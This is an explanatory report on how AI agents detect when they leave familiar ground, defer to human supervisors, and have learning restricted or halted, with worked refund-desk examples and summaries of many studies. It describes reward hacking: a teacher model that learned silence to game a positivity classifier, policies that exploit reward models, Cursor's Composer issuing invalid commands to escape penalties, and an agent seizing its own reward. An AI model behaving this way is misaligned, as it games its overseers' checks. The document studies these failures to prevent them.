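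The household simulator includes a planner that calculates how many steps remain to the goal, and the researchers counted a step as an error if it increased that number. In runs with an error, the first one came about 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama, and both models' stated confidence in that action was about 85%. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error. Yet only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded, compared with about 78% and 71% of the runs without one. Harder tasks probably explain part of this gap, since they make both errors and failure more likely. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps the agents spent undoing the damage, which would leave little time to act on an alarm that comes late in the run.

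## Deferring to a human or another system

An alarm is useful only if the agent then does something better than carrying on. Deferral is the most common response, but each deferral uses time or other resources, so the agent needs a rule for when to ask.

### The price of asking

Suppose a decision has a 2% chance of causing a $1,000 error, and asking a supervisor takes $5 worth of time. Acting alone costs $20 on average, so the agent should ask. More generally, let p be the agent's chance of error, q the supervisor's, L the cost of an error and c the cost of the query. Asking pays if

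(p − q) L > c.

A perfect supervisor is worth the $5 fee whenever p is above 0.5%. A supervisor who is wrong on 1.6% of such cases saves only $4, so the agent should act alone. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule for any expert, which is to query when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee.

Estimating p is hard because neither an OOD score nor a model's confidence gives it reliably outside the support. The shop can still judge a detector by its total cost. The detector that flagged about 127 small claims a day and nine or ten of the ten laptop claims would cost about $680 a day in supervisors' time. Assuming an error on a laptop claim costs $900 and supervisors make no errors, the detector saves money if the agent would have got more than about 8% of the laptop claims wrong.

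### Asking before it is too late

The cost rule fails if the agent applies it only to the next step. Suppose the agent handles a $900 claim in two steps. It first tells the customer that the claim is approved, which binds the shop, and then sends the money. There is a 30% chance that a supervisor would have refused the claim. Sending the message causes no immediate loss, so under the rule the agent doesn't spend $5 on a query. At the second step the shop must pay whatever the supervisor thinks, so a query would save nothing there either. The agent never asks, and the expected loss is $270.

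Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, compare deferring now with deferring one step later. In one future, the expert takes the present decision. In the other, the agent takes it. Both continue with the same mixture of agent and expert. If V is the expected total reward from here on and c is the cost of deferral, the agent defers when

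P(V if the agent acts now < V if the expert acts now − c) > τ.

The probability reflects uncertainty about how the environment works. The method learns from records of experts' decisions, draws many plausible models of the environment, and counts those in which deferring is the better choice. If that is true in 30 out of 100 models and τ is 0.25, the agent defers. At the refund desk, asking before the message is sent would be worth $265 more than not asking.

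In a synthetic test of 15 steps, one bad state took away 5 points and every other state added 1. The agent's policy made its mistakes a few steps before the bad state. Alone, it scored −1.8, compared with 5.5 for the expert. The sequential method scored 8.0 and deferred on 51% of steps. A version based only on the immediate reward, with no penalty for deferring, deferred only once the agent was already in the bad state. After tuning, this version did best by deferring at every step, which only matched the expert's score. In a diabetes simulator, where treatments take effect quickly, the two versions scored about the same (36.9 and 36.8).

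Asking late did harm in the synthetic test, although the test's bad state was not strictly irreversible. The method also needs records that show where actions lead. If nobody has recorded a kind of case, the plausible models for it mostly reflect the designer's starting assumptions.

### "I don't know" as an answer

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a standard for learners that can decline to answer. For each input, the learner must either give an answer within ε of the truth or reply "I don't know" and receive the correct answer, possibly with noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must give no wrong answers during the whole run. The number of "I don't know" replies must also stay below a limit calculable in advance. An adversary may choose the inputs, so the guarantee still holds when the learner's own behaviour changes the inputs it receives, which is true of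 few guarantees in earlier sections.

If there are finitely many possible rules and the answers have no noise, a simple method meets the definition. The learner keeps every rule that fits the answers so far. If these rules all agree on a new input, it gives their answer, and otherwise it asks. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so N rules require at most N − 1 questions. In one of the paper's examples, a fight breaks out at a bar whenever one particular customer is there and another is not, and the learner doesn't know who the two are. With ten customers there are 90 possible pairs, so the learner needs at most 89 questions to predict the outcome for all 1,024 possible groups.

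A learner that never guesses can need a very large number of questions. Suppose the rule it is learning requires some unknown subset of n conditions to hold. A learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong can need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions, or about a million for n = 40. Noisy answers increase the number further. Estimating how often supervisors refuse one kind of claim to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 738 answers under the standard bound.

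The ideal also assumes that the true rule is among the candidates. If it is not, the candidates may all agree on a wrong answer, as the members of an ensemble can.

### Asking a mentor to avoid catastrophe

Some errors allow no repair, and for these even a tiny average error rate can be too high. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore study the chance of getting through the whole run. At step t, the agent sees an input x_t and either takes an action y_t or asks a mentor, whose policy is π. Let μ_t(x, y) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent's regret is

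∏ μ_t(x_t, π(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t),

which is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout minus the agent's. The agent never observes μ. It learns only what the mentor would do, and only when it asks.

To learn anything about cases it has not asked about, the agent needs an assumption, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. For some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

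|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖.

In words, the mentor's action for a similar case is almost as safe as the mentor's action for this one.

Even so, in general, if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1. In the worst case, then, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a mentor who never would. The proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. With L = 1, each wrong action adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding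 catastrophe falls to about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result adds that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm combines three rules:

1. Keep a weight for each candidate policy, and follow one drawn according to the weights.
2. With a small probability, ask the mentor anyway, and reduce the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
3. Ask whenever the input is too far from every earlier question to which the mentor answered with the action now proposed.

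The first two rules make mistakes rare, and the third limits the damage from each one. The third is an out-of-distribution detector, except that it measures distance only to cases that support the proposed action. With this algorithm, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question tend to zero as the run gets longer.

They may do so very slowly. With n features, regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of questions as T^(−1/(4n+2)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million steps give 0.01 and 10% for one feature, but 0.52 and 72% for ten. The guarantee also depends on all of the following:

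- The mentor is always available and answers before the agent has to act.
- The mentor's policy never changes, and it is nearly always safe. The guarantee only says that the agent does almost as well as the mentor.
- The agent knows the class that contains the mentor's policy, the length of the run and the finite list of actions.
- Either the class has a finite VC dimension and no small region of inputs is too likely, or the class meets a stricter limit (a finite Littlestone dimension) and the inputs may be arbitrary. The stricter limit excludes even a single cut-off on a continuous scale.
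- Local generalization holds for the distance that the agent measures.

The argument depends mostly on the last assumption. Two patients' records may differ only in a line that mentions a penicillin allergy. Most measures of similarity would put them close together, yet the right prescription for one patient could kill the other. A measure that gives allergies enough weight would solve this, but someone has to know beforehand that allergies matter. The condition on likely regions is also hard to meet for a learning agent, which may repeatedly return to a few inputs that exploit a flaw.

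In this model, the agent and the mentor face the same inputs, so the comparison ignores the loss if an early action shuts the agent out of good states for ever. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) start the agent and the mentor in the same state and let each continue from wherever its own actions lead, without resets. They give an example with two unexplored actions, one leading to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. Without help, no agent can tell which is which. They prove that, with a mentor, local generalization and standard learning assumptions, the average loss per step relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both tend to zero, even with infinitely many states. The total loss may still grow. The average loss shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where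 T is the number of steps and n the number of features, so with ten features, halving it takes about four million times as many steps.

### Answers that become labels

A supervisor's answer settles one case and can also serve as a label. Once supervisors judge the laptop claims the agent passes to them, the labelling process can produce labelled examples of such claims, so the support widens to include them.

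DAgger, which has an expert label the states a learner reaches, shows how much this can help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced the method in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and used it to train a program to steer a kart around a track from which it could fall. Ordinary imitation did not improve with more laps by the human expert, because the laps were all alike and never showed how to recover. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images each round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the imitator kept getting stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped early and never showed how to get free. It learned to escape once the expert had labelled the positions where it got stuck.

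The guarantee depends on how well the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. Over T steps, the learner's extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is its error rate on the states it visits and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over. With T = 100 and ε = 0.1%, uTε is 0.2 if u is 2, and 10 if u is 100.

In DAgger the expert labels every state the agent visits, whereas an agent that defers gets labels only where it asks. If it asks only after an alarm, it never gets labels for its errors on cases that look familiar, so retraining won't correct them. Asking at random as well, as in the second rule of Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, partly fixes this. With enough labels, an imitator that asks for help can also serve as a base for reinforcement learning.

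### Systems that ask for help

KnowNo, a robot planner from 2023, uses conformal prediction to build a set of things the user might mean, and asks whenever the set contains more than one (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026, *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*). If someone says "bring me the cup" and two cups are on the table, the robot should ask which one. If a request is unlike those used for calibration, the set may contain only one option, and the wrong one, so the robot does not ask.

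The system an agent defers to may be another model. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) let a smaller language model choose each action and call a larger one when the smaller model's uncertainty passes a threshold. They first measured uncertainty on 2,411 steps that a language model had judged correct or incorrect. The average entropy of the tokens in the chosen action distinguished correct from incorrect steps with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.60 for the tokens in the preceding reasoning. They then set the threshold to give about five calls to the larger model per run.

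The table shows success rates for Qwen3-80B as the smaller model and GPT-5.2 as the larger one, with a score based on the probability of the action's tokens.

| Who decides | Household jobs (400 runs) | Key-and-door puzzle (200 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model alone | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| Calls to the larger model at random steps | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| Calls when uncertain | 80.8% | 95.0% |
| Larger model alone | 78.3% | 99.0% |

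On the household jobs, the smaller model matched the larger one by calling it on about 15% of steps. But random calls produced about 70% of the gain, and the remaining 3.8 points are little more than sampling error. Calls triggered by uncertainty still beat random ones in every pairing of models that the researchers tried. On the household jobs, most of these calls came late in the run, when the smaller model was already far into a bad trajectory. Joshi and colleagues' method tries to avoid such late calls. At the refund desk, a larger model would also know no more than the smaller one about what the supervisors want.

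Uncertainty is also an imperfect guide because an agent can be unsure when one more supervisor's opinion would hardly help, as with the torn coat on which supervisors split evenly. Kiyani and colleagues therefore focus on whether help would improve the result. They define the missed-support error as the rate at which the agent acts alone when help would have produced a better output. To keep this error within a given limit while asking as rarely as possible, the agent should ask whenever the probability that help would improve the output exceeds a threshold.

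Nobody can observe the effect of help that the agent didn't ask for, so the algorithm also asks with probability μ when its score is below the threshold. It compares the outputs with and without help, then adjusts the threshold and the score. The guarantee holds without assumptions about how the data arise, but it is loose. With μ = 10%, a step size of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the error can exceed its target by about 20 percentage points even after 10,000 cases in which help would have mattered.

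The researchers tested the algorithm with three language models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics. They set the target to the error rate each model reached when it decided for itself whether to ask for help. With this target, scores learned from a numerical summary of the input required fewer requests for help in all 12 combinations of model and task. Scores based on raw confidence were unstable and sometimes required far more requests. The help was simulated, for example by revealing test results already in the dataset. Each case was a separate task, so the experiments don't show what happens when failing to ask for help in one case changes the cases that follow.

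### Tired experts, unfamiliar cases and delay

People tire, but most of these methods assume the expert gives consistently good answers. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses a mammogram-reading curve in which radiologists' recall, the share of real cases they catch, falls from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

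Declines of this size can reverse the cost rule's result. Suppose a supervisor catches 78% of the agent's errors when fresh and 66% when tired, and wrongly overturns 17% of its correct decisions when fresh and 28% when tired. Each wrong reversal costs the shop $50. With a 2% chance of a $1,000 error and a $5 fee per query, the shop gains about $2.30 by querying a fresh supervisor and loses about $5.50 by querying a tired one. False alarms add to the fatigue. At three minutes each, the 137 or so flagged claims a day would take a supervisor almost seven hours.

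Mou and colleagues let the decision to defer depend on the time and on the expert's recent record. They tested this on small photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators. For one annotator, whose accuracy fell sharply late in the session, the accuracy of the whole system rose from 90.4% to 93.7%. Replaying that annotator's 200 real answers gave a similar gain. Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of decline, since hiding the expert's record lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. The record matters more when an expert departs from the pattern, but it covers only deferred cases, so a system that rarely defers can't detect that the expert has recovered. The system also keeps more cases for itself when the expert's apparent accuracy is below the model's confidence. This is dangerous outside the support, where that confidence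 may be unfounded, as on a laptop claim.

An expert with predictable errors can still be useful. Montreuil and colleagues give the example of a weather model that always forecasts too high. Their method learns to correct such errors while it learns which expert to ask. A poor early correction makes a good expert look bad, so the method gives a bonus to experts whose corrected error might still turn out to be low. On four streams of predictions, it had a lower total cost than seven methods that used the experts' answers uncorrected. When the fee for a query rose fiftyfold on one stream, the method went from querying in 96% of rounds to 0.1%. The experts were other models or simulated sensors, and the true outcome appeared after every round. A refund desk has no such feedback, and a correction learned on kettles may not work for laptops.

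None of these experiments gives experts a kind of case that is new to them, yet that is the situation an alarm about leaving the support is most likely to create. The supervisor who receives the first laptop claim has some advantages over the agent, such as the ability to call the manufacturer or consult a colleague. But if the supervisor guesses, the guess becomes a label, and local generalization spreads any error to every similar claim. The shop could mark first answers as provisional and wait for a second opinion before training on them, though this would require more queries.

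Delay can also be a problem. In Plaut and colleagues' models, the mentor answers within the same step. A customer can wait a day for a refund, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres if the driver takes five seconds to take over. The driver then faces a different situation from the one that triggered the alarm. The agent needs either a safe action to take in the meantime or an alarm at least five seconds before the danger. A slow detector leaves less time for the handover.

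## Restricting or halting learning

Deferral protects only the decision that the agent hands over. In the training that follows, a high score on an unfamiliar case still makes the policy more likely to seek out such cases. Engineers can intervene in training by ending a trajectory when it leaves the support of the supervision, lowering the reward for leaving, or stopping policy updates.

### Ending the trajectory

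*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) trains a policy entirely from fixed records of past behaviour. It fits a simulator to the records and trains the policy inside it. Without a safeguard, the policy drifts towards situations where the simulator wrongly predicts high rewards.

MOReL therefore divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. In the theory, a pair is known only if there is a guarantee that the predicted and true probabilities of any set of next states differ by at most α, so a pair can be unknown even if its prediction is right. Nobody has such guarantees in practice, so the researchers trained four networks from different random starts and marked a pair as unknown if any two predictions differed by more than a chosen threshold. An unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and which gives a penalty of κ at every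 later step.

Suppose the refund agent practises in a simulator of this kind. Rewards lie between −5 and 5, and each step counts 10% less than the one before. Handling small claims carefully earns 1 per step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The simulator predicts that paying laptop claims at once would earn 3 per step, for a total of 30, but its four networks give different predictions of what customers would do next. With κ = 5, the laptop path therefore earns 3 once and then −5 forever, for a total of 3 − 0.9 × 5/0.1 = −42, so the policy keeps to small claims. If the prediction of 30 was right, the policy misses out on 20 in total reward.

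In return, the simulator can't flatter a policy by much. If it has the right starting states, R is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount (0.9 here), then any policy's value in the pessimistic simulator is at most its real value plus

2γRα / (1 − γ)².

With R = 5 and α = 1%, this margin is 9, which is almost the whole value of the careful policy. The guarantee is therefore of little use here unless the simulator is accurate to about 0.1%. The practical version relies on agreement among four networks and does not have this guarantee.

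MOReL still worked well on simulated walking and running robots, with the best average result in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset, compared with 5 for the best earlier method. Training in a simulator without HALT was competitive at first, but in three of the four environments performance could collapse after a few hundred updates. Learning with HALT was stable. The quality of the records still limited the results. On a four-legged robot, MOReL scored about 3,660 with records from a half-trained policy and 1,000 with records of random movements.

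Disagreement between networks can also cause false alarms. For instance, when an object may slip either left or right, each network can predict something different despite plentiful data. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a learned "energy", a number that is low for plausible next states and high for implausible ones. They train it to distinguish real next states from near misses, made by slightly altering compressed versions of the real ones. The simulated run ends if even the most plausible next state the model can find has too high an energy. They report better predictions over several steps and higher returns, particularly where data are sparse or the dynamics irregular.

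Their value calculation assigns zero to everything after a cut-off. This discourages the policy from reaching a cut-off only where continuing would have positive value. In a task where every step has a negative reward, ending early could score higher than continuing. MOReL avoids this by making HALT the worst possible outcome.

Both methods cut off imagined trajectories, which harms nobody. Ending a real one halfway through a laptop claim leaves a customer without an answer.

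### A penalty for leaving a base policy

Developers of language models usually let the response finish and charge the policy for moving away from a base policy, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / β(a)),

where π is the new policy, β is the base policy and the sum runs over all actions. It is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken over the new policy's own actions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the base policy pays 10% of claims, refuses 30% and requests evidence for 60%, and the new policy changes these shares to 80%, 10% and 10%, the divergence is 1.37 nats. If the base policy never paid at all, it would be infinite.

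In the usual procedure, the policy receives the reward model's score for the whole response, minus a KL penalty of ν log(π(a)/β(a)) for each token a, where ν sets the penalty's strength. If a token's probability rises from 1% under β to 50% under π, the penalty is 3.9ν each time the policy produces that token. Conformal Policy Control, described earlier, caps the same ratio and calibrates the cap against measured losses, whereas the KL penalty only lowers the reward for high ratios.

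A penalty for departing from a base policy is only as good as that policy. Nobody can write down a trusted person's policy, so developers use a model that predicts what people would do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to this model without staying close to the person.

In their example, a trusted supervisor has two possible actions and never takes the second, such as paying a laptop claim without a serial number. The imitator gives that action a probability of 1%, a small error that makes the divergence from supervisor to imitator 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the supervisor, because it sometimes does what the supervisor never does. The agent can also pay such claims far more often while its divergence from the imitator stays modest.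 That divergence is 1.6 nats if it pays them half the time and 4.6 nats if it pays all of them.

### Why unprecedented situations are worse

One might hope that more demonstrations would shrink that 1% to nothing. Cohen and colleagues prove that for an ideal Bayesian imitator they need not. This imitator considers every computable rule the person might be following and gives each a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that shorter rules start with more weight. The proof concerns an event that has never happened before:

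1. Take any rule that might describe the person. Construct a twin that behaves identically until the event occurs and afterwards pursues nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The twin's program needs only a few extra parts: descriptions of the reward and the event, a number that sets the target, and a short search procedure. If these take Δ extra bits, the twin's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
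3. Until the event occurs, the twin and the original predict the same actions, so no amount of data can favour the original.
4. When the event occurs, the twins therefore still hold a share of roughly 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's belief. An agent that switches to the reward-seeking policy diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits.

Suppose Δ is 20. The twins' share is then about one in a million, and switching takes about 14 nats over the whole remaining run. If 10,000 actions remain, that averages 0.0014 nats per action, so a per-action limit would hardly restrict switching. Real descriptions would be longer than 20 bits, but their length doesn't grow with the number of actions left.

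More data helps only because more of the simple events will already have occurred in it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. At the refund desk, "the first claim above $200" is a very simple event.

The result depends on strong assumptions, including an ideal Bayesian imitator, which no real system is. The theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy exists within the limit, but not that training will find it. The result is alarming only if nearly maximal reward is bad, as it would be if the agent could get it by taking control of the reward itself. The theorem also measures value using the imitator's predictions of the world. Still, its first step applies more widely. In a new situation, a predictor that represents its uncertainty accurately can't rule out much,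 and an optimiser can pick whichever remaining possibility best serves its objective.

Replacing the KL divergence with a different measure of distance would not help. Total variation, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. Under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely than under the base policy are those that maximise reward, even if the base policy is the trusted person's own. A limit on the KL divergence at least prevents the agent from taking actions that the base policy would never take.

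### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. A small classifier rated the positivity of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Fixed penalties were hard to tune, so the researchers built a hard limit into the policy, which let it diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over a whole 256-token conversation.

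With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5, so a long series of them added up to a large reward. The teacher used most of its 20 nats in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted further silence, so staying silent used almost none. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original Mixtral to be the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% with the 20-nat agent.

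A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the base model would show about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that real teachers fall silent in this way even that often, which would put the agent further from people than from the model of people. When conversations were longer but the total limit was the same, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the divergence per token had fallen. Developers should therefore monitor the total divergence over a conversation.

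The experiment is small, with three usable runs at each limit. It supports the claim that an agent penalised for departing from an imitator incurs little penalty for continuing simple, unhuman behaviour, but it does not test whether reward-seeking behaviour incurs little penalty because it is simple to describe, since silence is simple for other reasons.

### An imitator that asks for help

They propose changing the imitator and keeping the KL limit. A Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all plausible rules. The pessimistic version keeps a set of the most plausible rules and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The table shows both applied to a laptop claim, with three equally plausible rules for the supervisor.

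| | Pay | Refuse | Request evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Rule B | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Rule C | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 10% | 33% | 57% |
| Minimum | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The minimum probabilities add up to only 80%, so the imitator hands the remaining 20% of decisions to a person. An agent with a finite divergence from the imitator can never pay this claim, because the imitator gives that action zero probability. If the set includes the supervisor's true rule, the minimum for each action is never higher than the supervisor's own probability for it, so a limit on the agent's divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the supervisor.

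If the set is wide enough, the true rule stays in it with a chosen probability, but the width needed depends on the true rule's prior weight, which nobody knows. A wider set leads to more disagreement and more questions, although the chance of asking shrinks towards zero over time. Nobody can yet compute such an imitator for a language model. An ensemble could stand in for the set of rules, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant rule. They also accept that an agent confined to what people might do will achieve less than a more capable one could.

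### Overoptimisation

If a penalty doesn't hold the policy back, training can continue past the point where it helps. Overoptimisation is training that keeps raising the reward model's score while real quality falls, as in the Atari runs with frozen reward models. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it systematically in 2023. Cohen and colleagues describe the study as pairing a "real" reward with a simpler proxy that agreed closely with it on the base policy's behaviour. As the policy trained on the proxy and diverged from the base, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly in an upside-down parabola, and the proxy's score alone can't show where the peak is.

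In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) connect the decline to the support of the preference data. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its labels. Each smaller model also learned to predict the next token in the preference data. They counted a response as unsupported if any token in it had a predicted probability of about 0.0001 or less.

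The share of unsupported responses rose during training. The researchers then compared each response with the starting model's answer to the same prompt and checked whether the small reward model and the large model preferred the same one. In three runs, they agreed for 72% to 76% of supported responses but only 58% to 62% of unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%.

The gap is consistent with reward models failing outside their support, but other things changed too. Late in training, the policy has had more time to find reward model errors of every kind. When the policy was trained without a penalty, its responses also grew towards the maximum length, and a longer response is more likely to include a rare token. If each token has a 0.05% chance of being unsupported, about 5% of 100-token responses will be flagged and 22% of 500-token ones. Leaving the support also doesn't explain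 every error, since the small model misjudged about one in four supported responses.

Dai and colleagues used the test as a penalty, assigning the lowest possible value to any unsupported token and leaving the values of supported tokens unchanged. A KL penalty, by contrast, penalises every move away from the starting policy, including moves within the support. In their tests, the true score under their method kept improving at distances from the starting policy where KL-penalised policies had begun to decline. In a separate experiment judged by GPT-4o, the method's final policy beat the starting model in 62% of comparisons, compared with 47% for a policy trained without a penalty. Raising the threshold tenfold or lowering it a thousandfold slowed improvement, so it needs to be set with some care.

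When a prompt itself lies outside the preference data, there may be no supported response to fall back on. The refund agent would face this problem with its first laptop claim, and a penalty that applies to every possible answer doesn't help it choose one.

### Counting outliers during training

An alternative is to let training run and watch for a sign that it should stop. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). It relies on a special reward model, InfoRM, which compresses each response into a short list of features and learns to keep only the information that helps predict people's preferences. The calculation has four steps:

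1. Collect responses from the starting model and from the current policy, and compute InfoRM's features for both.
2. Measure the squared Mahalanobis distance of each new response from the centre of the starting model's responses.
3. Convert the distance into a p-value, the chance that a response from the starting model would lie at least as far out. This assumes that the starting model's features follow a bell curve.
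4. Report the share of new responses with a p-value below 0.01.

With two features, the p-value is exp(−D²/2). A response with a D² of 6 has a p-value of 0.05 and passes, while one with a D² of 12 has a p-value of 0.002 and counts as an outlier. If the policy had not changed, about 2 in 200 responses would be outliers, and 7 or more would occur only about 0.5% of the time. If 30 of 200 are outliers, MOP is 15% and something has clearly changed. The operator could then stop and return to an earlier version. These error rates are approximate because real features don't follow a bell curve exactly, and the researchers filter them to bring them closer to one.

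They tested four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, and the quality of the policy's answers, as judged by GPT-4, fell in the later stages. Responses that exploited the reward model lay much further out than normal ones by Mahalanobis distance, but Euclidean and cosine distance did not separate the two groups. In the feature space of an ordinary reward model, outliers were not a reliable sign of exploitation. MOP stayed low when the researchers penalised Mahalanobis distance during training, but this is weak evidence of success because the policy was trained to keep that distance small.

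GPT-4 also decided which responses counted as exploiting the reward model, using a list of known patterns such as excessive caution, irrelevant answers and repetition. The results therefore show that MOP finds the kinds of exploitation that GPT-4 was told to look for. GPT-4 could fail to label a new kind, and if that kind had ordinary features, MOP could fail to flag it too.

MOP also measures distance from the starting model's responses, which may differ from the responses that people judged. In these experiments, the starting model was trained on one collection of conversations and the reward model on preference labels for two others. A response could therefore be an outlier and still lie inside the support of the labels, or lie outside that support without being an outlier.

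### Stopping when outside evaluations fall

Fresh evaluations measure quality more directly. *EvalStop*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), is a stopping rule for companies that train many customers' models on shared computers. It evaluates each model at regular intervals on tests not used in training. If the score falls twice in a row, it stops the run and keeps the best saved version.

The researchers tested the rule on 200 simulated training runs, repeated with five random seeds. In the main test, 80% of the runs used a reward model, and 60% of those were overoptimising. The table compares the rule with two simpler ones.

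| Stopping rule | Overoptimising runs it stopped | Other runs it stopped | Share of stops that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in evaluation score | 99.3% | 1.5% | 98.3% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% | 57.0% |
| Stop every run with a reward model at 65% of its length | 100% | 64.5% | 57.1% |

These figures come from simulated training curves. The researchers programmed overoptimising runs to peak between 55% and 75% of the way through and then decline, and healthy runs to keep improving. The test therefore shows how well the rule handles noisy evaluations when overoptimisation appears as a falling score, but not how often real overoptimisation appears that way. With the noisiest evaluations, the rule caught only 70% of the overoptimising runs and stopped 14% of the healthy ones.

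Real runs also level off, and noise alone can then trigger the rule. If quality is constant and evaluation errors are independent, the chance of two consecutive falls within six evaluations is about 52%. Stopping such a run loses little but would make the rule look less precise than it does in the table.

The delay before stopping depends on how often the model is evaluated. If quality peaks at 60% of the run and evaluations come every 15%, the second fall in quality appears at 90%. With evaluations every 5%, it appears at 70%. As long as nobody uses the model during training, the saved version limits the damage to wasted computing time. The refund agent handles real claims while it learns, so a late stop costs the shop money.

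Evaluations can catch errors on familiar cases, which measures of distance are not designed to do. But they require new judgements, and a random sample can miss a rare problem. If supervisors check 200 decisions after each update and 1% of claims are for laptops, the sample will contain about two laptop claims. MOP needs no new labels and can run on every batch, so an operator could use it to decide when to run an evaluation and which cases to include.

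### Lost improvement and avoided harm

Every restriction gives up some improvement. Miao and colleagues trained Llama2-7B against InfoRM with either a KL penalty or their own penalty on Mahalanobis distance. On prompts that asked for help, GPT-4 preferred the answers from the Mahalanobis version 57% of the time and those from the KL version 13%, and the rest were ties. On prompts that tested harmlessness, the figures were 30% and 24%. The KL penalty therefore seems to have held back the policy's helpfulness a good deal and its safety much less.

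For a decision to stop, let p be the chance that training is doing harm when an alarm sounds, h the harm that stopping would avoid if so, and g the improvement that it would forgo if not. Stopping pays if

p h > (1 − p) g.

Suppose another week of healthy learning would save the shop $1,000 and another week of overoptimisation would cost it $5,000. The shop should then stop learning if the probability of overoptimisation, p, is above about 17%. An alarm from a detector would justify stopping even if only 57% of its alarms were correct, although a detector that misses most harmful runs would still let them continue. If the weekly cost of overoptimisation, h, were only $500, the same detector's alarms would not justify stopping.

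Learning can resume with a wider support after supervisors label the cases that caused the alarm and engineers retrain the reward model. In the Atari experiments, a continuing supply of labels prevented persistent exploitation. While learning is halted, the shop should also return to a version of the policy from before the drift.

Discarding only the flagged experience lets the agent keep learning from the rest, but the agent can exploit this rule. Cursor's Composer exploited a similar one by issuing invalid commands. A refund agent could likewise learn to get difficult claims flagged so that bad decisions on them no longer count against it. To prevent this, flagged cases would need their own penalty, as the HALT state has in MOReL.

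## Failures that look familiar to the detector

Deferring and halting both depend on an alarm, but some failures leave a detector very little to detect. The shorter return window changed the right answer without changing the claims, and a network's features for dogs overlapped with its features for cats. An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from correct supervision, then apply it confidently in a situation that looks almost the same as training.

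### The coin and the end of the level

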